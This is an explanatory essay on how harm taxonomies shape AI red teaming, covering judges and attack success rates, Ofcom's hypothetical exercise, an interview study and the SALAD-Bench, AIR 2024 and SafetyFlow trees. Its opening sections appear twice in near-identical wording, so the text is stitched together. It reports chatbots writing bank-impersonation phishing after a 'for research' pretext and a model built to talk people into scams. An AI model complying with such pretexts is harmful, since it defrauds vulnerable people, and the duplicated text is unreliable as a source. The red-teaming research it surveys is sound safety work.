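# How the design of harm taxonomies shapes what AI red teaming can detect

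## What red teams use harm categories for

Red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system, by hand or by machine, to find ways to make it behave harmfully. By the 1960s, the US military used the term for teams that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and computer security specialists later borrowed it for people who think like an intruder. AI developers took it up in earnest after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later rescinded, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 survey, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues objected that this wording leaves open which flaws a team should look for.

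Red teams usually work from a list of harms. A harm taxonomy, or scheme, is a set of defined categories for sorting harmful behaviour, such as hate speech, self-harm, fraud and weapons. Some schemes arrange their categories as a tree, and others describe each case on several dimensions. They also vary widely in size and scope. *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists 26 schemes. One, by the safety firm ActiveFence, has four categories, while the scheme from Anthropic's early red-teaming work has twenty.

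A chatbot might write a message that poses as a bank and convinces an elderly person to give away an account number. This is fraud because the person is about to lose money, a privacy harm because someone else now has their personal data, and impersonation because the message pretends to come from an institution. If the message works by frightening the reader into acting quickly, it is also manipulation.

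The case resembles real events. In a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2025) republished, reporters tested six major chatbots, and four of them (ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) wrote text messages posing as Bank of America or Chase to get customers to click a malicious link. Each refused at first but complied when the reporter said the request was for research. Separately, Reuters and a Harvard researcher sent AI-written scam emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The reporters had narrowed several dozen emails to the nine they thought most likely to work, so the figure is a poor estimate for an average scam email, and the trial collected no banking details.

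A red team using Anthropic's twenty tags could file the bank message under either "Fraud & deception" or "Soliciting personally identifiable information". ActiveFence's four categories are hate, misinformation, self-harm and suicide, and child abuse and exploitation. None clearly covers the message unless the team interprets misinformation very broadly. The general question is which failures a scheme makes easy to find, hard to find, or impossible to count.

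### Judges and attack success rates

To count successful attacks, red teams need a judge to decide whether each attack worked. The judge may be a person, but *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers often use a list of refusal phrases, a safety classifier (a program trained to label text as safe or unsafe) or a language model with written instructions. Researchers usually summarize the results as the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful.

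Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J that takes a prompt P and the system's response R and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. In the simplest case, with one response to each of n prompts,

ASR = [J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)] / n

so 500 successes in 10,000 attacks make an ASR of 5%.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on two decisions that Chouldechova and colleagues keep separate: which harmful requests the prompts should represent, and what kind of response counts as undesirable. The judge only approximates the success criteria, often poorly. A harm taxonomy can shape both decisions, so a flaw in it can affect the ASR through either one. A bad definition of undesirable behaviour can also be perfectly precise. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a team that counts any response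 containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable, which produces an ASR unrelated to safety.

### Four points where categories enter an exercise

*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, describes a hypothetical red teaming exercise from start to finish. A social media service used mostly by children wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images. Its red team tests whether the chatbot will generate eating disorder content.

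Red teams first use harm categories to choose what to attack. The team in Ofcom's example agrees on a definition of eating disorders, collects examples of content that would and would not meet it, and decides which disorders to cover, such as anorexia, bulimia and binge eating. Ofcom estimates that the whole exercise takes 143 person-days for this one harm. Teams can't test everything at that level of effort, so the list of categories also determines where they spend money. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that Microsoft's AI red team also begins by deciding which vulnerabilities to target. They advise working backwards from the damage that could follow, instead of starting from attack techniques.

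A harm without a category can drop out of testing before anyone has typed a prompt. Suppose the service's list covers eating disorders, self-harm, suicide and pornography, the content that British law gives top priority in protecting children. The team then has no reason to test whether the chatbot will write messages impersonating a bank. The final report will contain no such messages, and a careless reader may conclude that the chatbot doesn't write them.

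Very broad categories can obscure what testers missed. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with limited time kept probing the same risk area because harmful outputs came easily there, so areas harder to attack may have gone untested. A category as broad as "illegal activity" could hide this pattern, since it could contain many attacks even if none involved fraud.

Ofcom's hypothetical team next invents personas to write prompts for, including a child who comes across eating disorder content while reading about exercise or celebrities, and a child with an eating disorder who searches for it. The team writes some prompts by hand, then has a language model generate variations until there are 10,000. These variations do little to fill a gap in the original definition, because they tend to stay close to the prompts they are based on.

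Testers also use the label to infer who is speaking and what they want. If the bank message belongs to fraud, a tester would naturally write as a scammer asking for a text in Chase's name. Under privacy, the tester would more likely check whether the chatbot leaks personal data or coaxes it out of the user. Under manipulation, the tester would need a longer conversation in which the chatbot itself does the persuading. Bullwinkel and colleagues built something like this last test. They connected a language model to speech software so that it could talk a person into a scam, and they recorded the possible impact as financial loss, identity theft "and other impacts". A model could refuse the scammer's request and still do badly in the longer conversation, so a team that writes only one of these kinds of prompt can miss failures that the others would reveal.

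Then the judge reads the responses, and the judge's categories need not match the ones behind the prompts. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for fake news, writes a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is false. A list of refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, because the model did not refuse. Safety classifiers can disagree about it, depending on whether their categories include misinformation. (In a review of 76 red-teaming papers, the same researchers found that many took their criteria for harm from earlier datasets, classifiers or judge instructions.)

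For the bank message, a missing category does more damage at the judging stage than at the planning stage. Suppose the chatbot complies in full, but the judge is a classifier trained only on hate, violence and sexual content. The classifier returns "safe", and the attack is counted as a failure in the attack success rate (ASR). The red team now has a false record that the model resisted, whereas leaving fraud out of the plan would only have left it without evidence.

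Badly drawn categories can also lead classifiers to flag harmless content. One developer told Ofcom about classifiers that were meant to catch pictures of children holding alcoholic drinks but flagged pictures of adults holding them. The category required both a child and an alcoholic drink, but the classifiers applied only the second condition. A fraud classifier that flags every message mentioning a bank and an urgent deadline would make the same mistake with an honest payment reminder.

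Last, the team counts the successful attacks and reports the results. In Ofcom's example, it calculates an overall ASR and separate rates for each type of eating disorder content and each attack technique. It finds that the chatbot produces distressing images more readily than distressing text, and that role-play prompts work especially well. The service then adds filters against those images and prompts. Because the service bases its filters on this breakdown, a weakness that isn't listed separately is less likely to get its own filter.

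Ofcom also advises teams to set a threshold for each harm, above which a model counts as unsafe. Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how reviewers categorize its outputs. Suppose 400 attacks yield 20 harmful bank messages and no other harm, and the team counts a model as unsafe if any category reaches ten successes. The model counts as unsafe if reviewers put all 20 messages under fraud, but not if they divide them evenly among fraud, privacy, impersonation and manipulation, because each category then has only five. The overall attack success rate is 5% in both cases.

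Developers do change their reporting categories. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" evaluations to remove overlap. It also renamed "violence" to "gore" to separate it from requests about illicit violent behaviour, but didn't change the underlying test. OpenAI explains these changes in the card's notes, but a reader who compared only the row labels with those of an earlier card would see one category disappear and another appear. The company still reports by category, and its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 again describes benchmark tests across categories of disallowed content.

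### Where the categories come from

The best account of how people arrive at their harm categories is *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), an interview study presented at the human–computer interaction conference CHI. Its 22 participants build or use red-teaming datasets (collections of prompts or conversations designed to draw out harmful behaviour). Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones.

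Those who reused a dataset often took over its definitions of harm along with its prompts. One participant described this as an "inherited definition of toxicity" from an earlier paper. Two of the twelve creators also worked within categories that other people had chosen, because they drew harmful requests from AdvBench and BeaverTails, both widely used collections. One of the two complained that BeaverTails lists more than 100 harmful actions, most of which restate the same action in other words. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that participants rarely challenged a definition once it was in place, though some did. One removed 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench benchmark because the labels did not fit his understanding of copyright violation.

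People who built datasets from scratch typically picked the categories that seemed relevant to them from published taxonomies. One participant assembling a dataset about social stigmas asked people for examples, read papers, and kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the US. Another considered a dataset representative because it had samples from every category of a published taxonomy, which is true only if the taxonomy is complete.

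A few participants started from real conversations between people and chatbots. They could still define the categories beforehand or derive them from the material. A doctoral student in Spain defined 22 categories of safety and bias risk before the red teaming began. A research engineer in South Korea collected forum discussions in which users described how they had "tamed" a social chatbot, and sorted what he found into six types of risk.

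Alvarado Garcia and colleagues see a trade-off between the two approaches. Predefined categories keep an exercise in line with its research goals but may overlook unexpected harms. Categories that emerge from the material can capture unanticipated harms, but they are more subjective and inconsistent because the researcher alone decides which interaction belongs to which risk. This reasoning seems right to me, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from comparing projects with different aims and materials, and nobody ran both methods on the same conversations to see what each one missed.

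## What red teams use harm categories for

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, by hand or by machine, to find ways to make it behave harmfully. The US military used the term by the 1960s for teams that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and computer security specialists borrowed it for people who think like an intruder. AI developers took it up in earnest after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later rescinded, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In their 2024 survey, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues objected that this wording leaves open which flaws a team should look for.

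Red teams usually work from a harm taxonomy, or scheme, which is a set of defined categories for sorting harmful behaviour, such as hate speech, self-harm, fraud and weapons. Some schemes arrange their categories as a tree, and others describe each case on several dimensions at once. *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists 26 schemes, which differ a good deal in size. One, by the safety firm ActiveFence, has four categories, while the scheme from Anthropic's early red-teaming work has twenty.

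A chatbot posing as a bank writes a message that convinces an elderly person to give away an account number. This is fraud because somebody is about to lose money, a privacy harm because the account number is personal data, and impersonation because the chatbot posed as an institution. If the message works by frightening the reader into acting quickly, it is also manipulation.

Similar things have happened. In a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), reporters tested six major chatbots, and four (ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) wrote text messages posing as Bank of America or Chase to get customers to click a malicious link. Each had refused at first but complied after the reporter said the request was for research. Separately, Reuters and a Harvard researcher sent AI-written scam emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The reporters had chosen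 the nine emails they thought most likely to work from several dozen, so the figure doesn't show how often people would click on an average scam email. The trial did not collect banking details.

A red team could file the bank message under either of two of Anthropic's twenty tags, "Fraud & deception" or "Soliciting personally identifiable information". ActiveFence's four categories are hate, misinformation, self-harm and suicide, and child abuse and exploitation. None obviously fits the message unless misinformation is defined very broadly. The general question is which failures a scheme makes easy to find, hard to find, or impossible to count.

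### Judges and attack success rates

To count successful attacks, red teams need a judge to decide whether each attack worked. The judge may be a person, but *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers often use a list of refusal phrases, a safety classifier (a program that labels text as safe or unsafe) or a language model with written instructions. Results are usually summarized as the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful.

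Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J that takes a prompt P and the system's response R and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. In the simplest case, with one response to each of n prompts,

ASR = [J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)] / n

so 500 successes in 10,000 attacks make an ASR of 5%.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on two decisions that Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish: which harmful requests the prompts should represent, and what kind of response counts as undesirable. The judge only approximates the criteria set by the second decision, often poorly. A harm taxonomy can shape both decisions, so a flaw in it can affect the ASR through the prompts, the success criteria, or both. A definition of undesirable behaviour can also be clear without being useful. Chouldechova and colleagues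 imagine a team that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable, which is a precise definition but produces an ASR unrelated to safety.

### Four points where categories enter an exercise

*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, describes a hypothetical exercise in detail. A social media service used mostly by children wants to add a chatbot that generates text and images. Its red team tests whether the chatbot will produce eating disorder content.

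Red teams first use harm categories to choose what to attack. In Ofcom's example, the team agrees on a definition of eating disorders, collects examples of content that would and would not meet it, and decides which disorders to cover, such as anorexia, bulimia and binge eating. Ofcom estimates that the whole exercise takes 143 person-days for this one harm. With that much work per harm, no team tests everything, so the list of categories also guides how a team spends its budget. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes a similar start at Microsoft, where the AI red team first determines which vulnerabilities to target. The paper recommends working backwards from the possible damage instead of starting from attack techniques.

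A harm without a category can drop out of testing before anyone writes a prompt. Suppose the service's list covers only eating disorders, self-harm, suicide and pornography, the content that British law gives top priority in protecting children. The team then has no reason to try to make the chatbot pose as a bank. The final report will contain no fake bank messages, and a careless reader may take their absence as evidence that the chatbot won't write them.

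Very broad categories can hide gaps in testing. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with limited time kept probing the same risk area because harmful outputs came easily there, so areas that were harder to attack may have gone completely untested. The same could happen within a category as wide as "illegal activity", where testers might record many attacks but none involving fraud.

To create prompts, Ofcom's hypothetical team first invents personas, including a child who comes across eating disorder content while reading about exercise or celebrities, and a child with an eating disorder who searches for it. The team writes prompts by hand, then has a language model produce variations until there are 10,000. These variations do little to fill a gap in the original definition of the harm, because they tend to stay close to the handwritten prompts.

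The label also affects whose voice the tester writes in. If the bank message is classed as fraud, the tester would naturally write as a scammer asking for a text in Chase's name. If it is classed as privacy, the tester would more likely check whether the chatbot leaks personal data or coaxes it out of the user. To test for manipulation, the tester needs a longer conversation in which the system itself does the persuading. Bullwinkel and colleagues built this kind of test by connecting a language model to speech software so that it could talk a person into a scam. They recorded the possible impact as financial loss, identity theft "and other impacts". A model could refuse the scammer's request and still do badly in the conversation, so a team that writes only one kind of prompt would miss other kinds of failure.

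Then the judge reads the responses, and the judge's categories need not match the ones behind the prompts. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a request for fake news with a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is false. A list of refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, because the model did not refuse. Safety classifiers can disagree about it, depending on whether their categories include misinformation. (In a review of 76 red-teaming papers, the same researchers found that many took their criteria for harm from earlier datasets, classifiers or judge instructions.)

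In the bank message example, a missing category does more damage here than at the planning stage. Suppose the chatbot complies in full, and the judge is a classifier that covers only hate, violence and sexual content. The classifier returns "safe", and the attack is counted as a failure in the ASR. The gap at the planning stage left the team with no evidence about fraud, but this one creates a false record that the model resisted.

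Badly drawn categories can also cause false positives. One developer told Ofcom about classifiers that were meant to catch pictures of children holding alcoholic drinks but flagged pictures of adults because they ignored the age condition. A fraud classifier that flags every mention of a bank and an urgent deadline would similarly flag an honest payment reminder.

Last, the team calculates and reports how often its attacks succeeded. In Ofcom's example, these results include an overall ASR and separate rates for each type of eating disorder content and each attack technique. The team finds that the chatbot produces distressing images more readily than distressing text, and that role-play prompts work especially well. The service then adds filters that target these two weaknesses. Because it bases its fixes on the breakdown, a weakness that isn't reported separately is less likely to get its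 own filter.

Ofcom also advises teams to set a threshold for each harm, above which a model counts as unsafe. Whether a model exceeds a threshold can depend on how reviewers categorize its outputs. Suppose 400 attacks yield 20 bank messages and no other harm, and the team sets the threshold at ten successes in any category. The model exceeds it if reviewers put all 20 messages under fraud, but not if they divide them evenly among fraud, privacy, impersonation and manipulation, which leaves five in each. The overall ASR is 5% in both cases.

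Developers sometimes change their reporting categories. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant (a system card is the safety document that accompanies a model), OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" evaluations because they overlapped. It also renamed "violence" to "gore", without changing the underlying test, to separate it from requests about illicit violent behaviour. A note in the card explains these changes, but a reader who compared only the row labels with those of an earlier card would see one category disappear and another appear. OpenAI still reports by category, and its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 describes benchmark tests across categories of disallowed content.

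### Where the categories come from

Much of what outsiders can learn about how people arrive at their harm categories comes from *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), an interview study presented at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. Its 22 interviewees build or use red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to draw out harmful behaviour. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones.

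Participants who reused a dataset often took over its definitions of harm along with its prompts. One described an "inherited definition of toxicity" from an earlier paper. Two of the twelve participants who created datasets also worked within other people's categories, because they drew on the widely used collections AdvBench and BeaverTails. The one who used BeaverTails complained that it lists more than 100 harmful actions, most of which restate the same action in other words. Some participants did push back, including one who removed 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench benchmark because the labels did not fit his understanding of copyright violation. But Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that participants rarely challenged a definition once it was in place.

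People who built datasets from scratch also relied on personal judgement, typically picking the categories that seemed relevant from published taxonomies. One participant, assembling a dataset about social stigmas, asked people for examples, read papers, and kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the US. Another participant considered a dataset representative because it had samples from every category of a published taxonomy, which holds only if the taxonomy is complete.

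A few participants started from real conversations between people and chatbots. They could still define the categories beforehand or derive them from the material. A doctoral student in Spain defined 22 categories of safety and bias risk before the red teaming began. A research engineer in South Korea collected forum discussions in which users described how to "tame" a social chatbot, and sorted the interactions into six types of risk.

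Alvarado Garcia and colleagues see a trade-off between these two approaches. Predefined categories keep an exercise in line with its research goals but may overlook unexpected harms. Categories that emerge from the material can capture those harms, but they are more subjective and inconsistent because the researcher decides which interaction belongs to which risk. This reasoning is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The study compared projects with different aims and materials, and did not run both methods on the same conversations to see what each one missed.

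The sample also tilts towards universities. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part. Companies have other sources for their categories. Ofcom reports that when Snap paid outside hackers to test its image features, it gave them about a hundred descriptions of images based on what its own terms and guidelines prohibit. Microsoft's red team works out its safety categories with the company's Office of Responsible AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the team's tasks include defining new categories, because benchmarks measure only harms that someone has already named.

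Interview participants tended to assess risk for a generic population, without considering groups such as young people or older adults separately. A dataset built that way might well contain the bank message, but it would have no place to record that the person who answered it was elderly.

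## Hierarchical schemes: harms arranged as a tree

In a hierarchical scheme, each category sits under one broader category. "Phishing" might sit under "fraud", and "fraud" under "crime". The narrowest categories are called leaves, and red teams often write prompts for one leaf at a time.

### Requirements for a true hierarchy

*The Role of Classification in Knowledge Representation and Discovery* (1999), by the information scientist Barbara Kwasnik, sets out what a true hierarchy requires. The paper is about classification in general, but its requirements apply easily enough to harms.

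Inclusiveness means that the top category contains everything below it, so it sets the scheme's scope. If the top category is "harmful text", no branch can include a harmful image.

Every child category must also be a kind of its parent, which is called an "is-a" relation. Phishing can therefore sit under fraud, but "bank customers" can't, even though bank customers are often victims of fraud.

Strict is-a links also imply inheritance and transitivity. Inheritance means that whatever is true of a parent category is true of its children, so if all fraud involves deceiving someone for gain, all phishing does too. Transitivity means that is-a links hold across levels, so if phishing is a kind of fraud and fraud is a kind of crime, phishing is a kind of crime.

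Sibling categories must differ according to a predictable rule that the designer chooses beforehand. A designer could divide fraud by channel (text message, email, phone call) or by victim. Dividing it into "phone fraud", "fraud against older people" and "tax fraud" mixes three rules, and a fraudulent phone call to a pensioner about unpaid tax would belong to all three categories. This division would also break mutual exclusivity, which requires each case to have only one place.

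Finally, each category needs necessary and sufficient criteria. Suppose a team defines phishing as impersonating a trusted party to obtain confidential information. Every phishing message must then have both features, and any message with both must count as phishing, even if a reviewer would rather file it under privacy. A definition such as "content that may be inappropriate" doesn't give reviewers specific features to check.

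### Three harm trees

*SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) sorts 21,318 harmful questions for testing language models into a three-level tree. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) arranges risks named in laws and company policies as a tree. In *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a group of AI agents built both a tree and a set of 23,446 test prompts, without human intervention during the run.

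| Tree | Categories at each level, top to bottom | Built from |
|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 6, 16, 66 | Earlier taxonomies and company policies |
| AIR 2024 | 4, 16, 45, 314 | 8 government and 16 company policies |
| SafetyFlow | 7, 51, 265 | SALAD-Bench, AIR 2024's benchmark and a third benchmark, Do-Not-Answer |

The reported counts are mostly consistent. Li and colleagues give 66 categories in their main text and 65 in parts of the appendix, but their full list has 66 rows. AIR 2024's four main branches have 38, 79, 52 and 145 leaves, which add up to the reported total of 314.

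None of the three is a true hierarchy. Several links in SALAD-Bench fail the is-a test because the child is a topic, not a harm. For example, "Management of critical infrastructure" is under "Security threats", and "Common sense" is under "Misinformation Harms". Some categories also don't inherit the malice that their branch implies. "Campaign materials" is in the "Malicious Use" branch, but a leaflet for a school board candidate isn't malicious. "Traffic and driving offenses" is in the same branch, under "Illegal activities", but someone who asks whether they can drive home after two beers may be about to break the law without malice.

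AIR 2024 breaks the is-a rule more systematically. Under discrimination it has two third-level categories, "Discriminatory Activities" and "Protected Characteristics". Pregnancy is a protected characteristic, but it isn't a kind of discrimination. AIR 2024 combines every activity with each of 20 characteristics to get 60 leaves, so there must be three activities. It also combines types of privacy violation with types of sensitive data to get 72 leaves. Together these make up 132 of the 314 leaves, or 42%. Each of these leaves draws on two categories at the level above, which amounts to a small faceted scheme inside the tree.

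The rule for dividing siblings also varies within a tree. In SALAD-Bench, "Unfair representation" follows a single rule, splitting stereotypes by the group they concern (race, age, disability, gender, religion and location). At the top of the same tree, however, "Malicious Use" depends on what the user intends, "Misinformation Harms" on whether the content is true, and "Socioeconomic Harms" on what gets damaged. A made-up news story could therefore go under "Misinformation Harms", under "Fake news" in the "Information & Safety Harms" branch, or under "Disinformation" in "Malicious Use".

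AIR 2024 has the same problem at its second level. In its "Content Safety Risks" branch, "Sexual Content" is a topic, while "Child Harm" is defined by the victim. "Societal Risks" contains "Political Usage" (a setting), "Economic Harm" (a type of damage), "Manipulation" (a method) and "Defamation" (a legal wrong). The leaves also overlap. The 11 under "Harassment" include bullying, humiliation, shaming and doxxing. Publishing someone's home address to humiliate them could count as all four. Doxxing is also a privacy violation, and privacy is in a different main branch.

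SafetyFlow's "Human Rights" dimension is the most mixed. Its nine categories include privacy violations, personal property, psychological influence, self-injuries and "Anthropomorphism of Chatbot", which is a system behaviour rather than a right. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some categories overlap across dimensions. Defamation appears under "Human Rights" when the victim is an individual, and under "Malicious Use", where the victim is typically an organisation such as a company. A red team measuring how readily a model defames people and companies has to check both dimensions.

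This overlap comes partly from how the system built the tree. Zhu and colleagues first asked language models to list every dimension of safety and then subdivide each one. The dimensions changed from run to run and the results had gaps, so the researchers merged three existing taxonomies instead and accepted some redundancy. The instability might suggest that harms have no natural tree structure. It could also come from the prompts or the randomness of the models' output, and Zhu and colleagues don't report an experiment to distinguish these explanations.

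Kwasnik's requirements matter because the main benefits of a tree depend on them. They may seem harsh for working documents, and she knew that real subjects often fail to meet them.

### Finding one parent for the bank message

The scam message from the previous section, in which a chatbot poses as a bank to get an older person's account number, could plausibly fit in at least six places in SALAD-Bench.

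| Domain | Task | Category | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Use | Fraud or deceptive action | Scams | 349 |
| Malicious Use | Fraud or deceptive action | Financial fraud | 367 |
| Malicious Use | Illegal activities | Financial crimes | 358 |
| Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms | Violation of personal property | Forge identity | 320 |
| Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms | Persuasion and manipulation | Psychological manipulations | 252 |
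| Information & Safety Harms | Privacy infringement | Leaking private information | 284 |

Some fit better than others. "Forge identity" fits poorly because it belongs to a task about using a person's identity without consent, and a bank isn't a person. "Leaking private information" suggests giving data away, but this chatbot collects it. The choice between the three financial categories is close to arbitrary. Li and colleagues also classify financial fraud inconsistently. Their written description of the tree gives it as an example of an illegal activity, but their full list puts it under fraud.

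"Scams" is probably the best choice. A team that files the message there records a failure under "Malicious Use" and none under the other two domains, so someone responsible for privacy who reads only the "Information & Safety Harms" results won't see the failure. The record also doesn't show that the chatbot impersonated an institution. A chatbot that does this might also pose as a hospital and ask for a medical history, with no money involved, and a filter for scam messages could easily miss that.

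The check Li and colleagues ran on their labels wouldn't reveal this loss. Three language models sorted the questions that came from public datasets, and a question's final category required all three to agree. That rule favours questions that clearly fit one category. Four of the researchers then reviewed a sample of 458 questions and agreed with 94.3% of the category labels. They were judging whether the assigned category was accurate. "Scams" is accurate for the bank message, so a reviewer could approve it without asking whether five other categories also fit.

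### What trees are good for

One good reason trees remain popular is that a short description of a parent category can stand in for a long list of its children. When Li and colleagues trained a language model as a judge, the taxonomy had to fit in the judge's input along with each conversation, and the models of early 2024 could take in only a limited amount of text. So they gave it descriptions of the six domains or the 16 tasks instead of all 66 categories. Current models accept much longer inputs, but shorter lists still help human readers, such as a manager who won't read 314 definitions but may well read four.

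A tree also supports inference from parent to child. If a company's policy forbids help with all security threats, a tester can conclude that it forbids help with malware, even if it never mentions malware. This works only where the is-a links are sound. For example, a rule against everything under "Malicious Use" in SALAD-Bench would also block the school board leaflet.

A tree lets a team count successful attacks in each leaf, add them up by task and domain, and show each reader the level of detail they need. Li and colleagues give this as a reason for their design, since a high overall safety score can hide a weak category. Each question has exactly one label, so none is counted twice, but the harms themselves may still overlap.

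A taxonomy with several levels of detail can also show where policies agree only superficially. Every company policy in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* covers harassment, a third-level category, but no company's policy mentions more than six of the 11 kinds of harassment at the fourth level. A flat list of broad categories would have hidden this difference, and the agreement would have been hard to see in a flat list of 314 narrow ones.

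Trees also make it easy to divide up work. A lead can give one tester "Security threats" and another "Defamation", and each receives a self-contained list. But the bank message could go untested, because the tester assigned to fraud and the one assigned to privacy might each assume that the other will cover it.

### Are harm trees premature?

Kwasnik thought that hierarchies suit mature fields, where people already know what the things are and how they relate. Applied to AI, her view gives an argument against harm trees:

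1. To build a tree, designers need to know the domain in advance.
2. Knowledge of AI harms is incomplete.
3. Once a tree is in use, people tend to stop looking for harms outside it.
4. So a tree built now ends the search too early.

A strict hierarchy does require prior knowledge, because nobody can choose one rule for dividing fraud, or write necessary and sufficient criteria for it, without knowing which differences matter. A looser tree can start from much less. AIR 2024 started without a theory of harm. It extracted every risk it found in the policies, line by line, and grouped similar ones until there were four branches. This produced the mixture of rules described above, which makes inheritance unreliable. The method also misses any risk that nobody has written into a policy. Still, a classification can be useful without a theory behind it. Biologists found Linnaeus's classification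 of living things useful long before Darwin explained, more than a century after its publication, why species resemble each other.

The policies are good evidence that knowledge of AI harms is incomplete. AIR 2024 found that no company policy mentioned the disempowerment of workers, so it took that category from the 2023 US executive order. Only Stability AI's policy covered non-consensual nudity, and only two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, covered fraudulent schemes as a separate category. Any company that built a tree from its own policy alone would have left out something that another had thought of. Still, some harms are better understood than others. People have been defining and prosecuting fraud for centuries, so a fraud branch is less premature than one for AI agents acting on their own, a risk that only six of the 13 sets of company policies discussed explicitly.

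The claim that people stop looking is the weakest part of the argument, because designers can revise a tree. AIR 2024 calls itself a work in progress, meant to be updated as policies change. Adding a leaf is easy. If criminals begin using cloned voices to empty bank accounts, designers can add "voice-cloning scams" under fraud without changing anything else. Changing the rule that divides the top level is much harder, because every prompt below it may need a new label.

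A tree becomes even harder to revise when other people reuse it. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a safety classifier from the software company ServiceNow. Its developers compared several taxonomies and adopted the 16 tasks of SALAD-Bench, which was then almost two years old. They considered, among other things, whether benchmark datasets were available for evaluation. This favors older trees, since a new tree starts with no datasets even if it is better. The developers added a separate taxonomy of adversarial attacks but kept the existing harm categories. SafetyFlow likewise inherited the branches of its predecessors.

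Relabelling now takes much less time. SafetyFlow started with two million prompts, and the agent that built the tree and sorted the prompts took 5.4 hours. Building the whole benchmark took about four days, compared with more than a month for earlier ones. A team can now try a different top level in an afternoon, although its new results won't be directly comparable with its old ones.

The argument gives more reason to be careful with the upper levels of a tree, which are the hardest to change and rest on the most guesswork, than to reject trees. It also isn't clear that the tree shape is what closes off the search. The interview study in the previous section found that dataset builders rarely challenged definitions they had inherited, and that habit would preserve a flat list just as well.

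### How branches steer the attack plan

The shape of a tree also affects how many attacks each harm receives. Suppose a team writes the same number of prompts for every leaf. The share that goes to a branch is then

share of prompts = leaves in the branch / leaves in the whole tree

so a branch gets more attention simply because somebody divided it more finely.

SALAD-Bench follows this pattern closely. "Malicious Use" has 26 of the 66 leaves (39%) and 8,756 of the 21,318 questions (41%). The coarser "Socioeconomic Harms" branch has five leaves (8%) but only 851 questions (4%), an average of 170 per leaf against 337 for "Malicious Use". Li and colleagues describe a minimum of 200 questions per category, but their full list gives 114 for "Labor issues" and 86 for "Trade affairs".

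This also matters within a branch, as the bank message shows. "Fraud or deceptive action" has eight leaves and 2,439 questions, while impersonation has a single leaf, "Forge identity", with 320 questions. A model that often agrees to impersonate institutions would face far fewer questions aimed at that weakness than a model that often agrees to help with fraud.

The combinations in AIR 2024 have an even larger effect. *AIR-BENCH 2024*, the benchmark based on it, has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per leaf. If they were spread evenly, "Legal & Rights-Related Risks" would get about 2,600 prompts and "System & Operational Risks", which includes cyberattacks, about 690. Much of this gap comes from a decision about notation. If the designers had listed the three discriminatory activities and the 20 protected characteristics separately, they would have had 23 leaves instead of 60. Because each activity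 is paired with each characteristic, adding one more characteristic creates three new leaves and so about 54 more prompts, while adding a new kind of cyberattack creates one leaf and about 18 prompts.

Extra prompts can still be useful. A model might treat people fairly by religion but unfairly by caste, and only separate tests would show it. *AprielGuard* similarly generated training data at a finer level than its 16 categories to get better coverage. But closely related leaves can also produce near-identical prompts. When Zhu and colleagues removed similar prompts across four benchmarks, about 30% of each proved redundant, and about 40% of AIR-BENCH. They don't break this down by branch, so the combined leaves are only a plausible cause.

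A branch with few prompts can also be where models fail most. In SafetyFlow's benchmark, "Toxicity" has 7,552 prompts and "Child & Sexual" has 1,069, the fewest of the seven dimensions. Across 20 models, mostly from 2025, the average rate of harmful responses was about 14% for "Toxicity" and 23% for "Child & Sexual", the highest of any dimension. The prompt counts reflect more than effort, because the system had already discarded duplicates and prompts that failed to draw out harmful responses. But they show that a team can't use a branch's size to judge where a model is weak.

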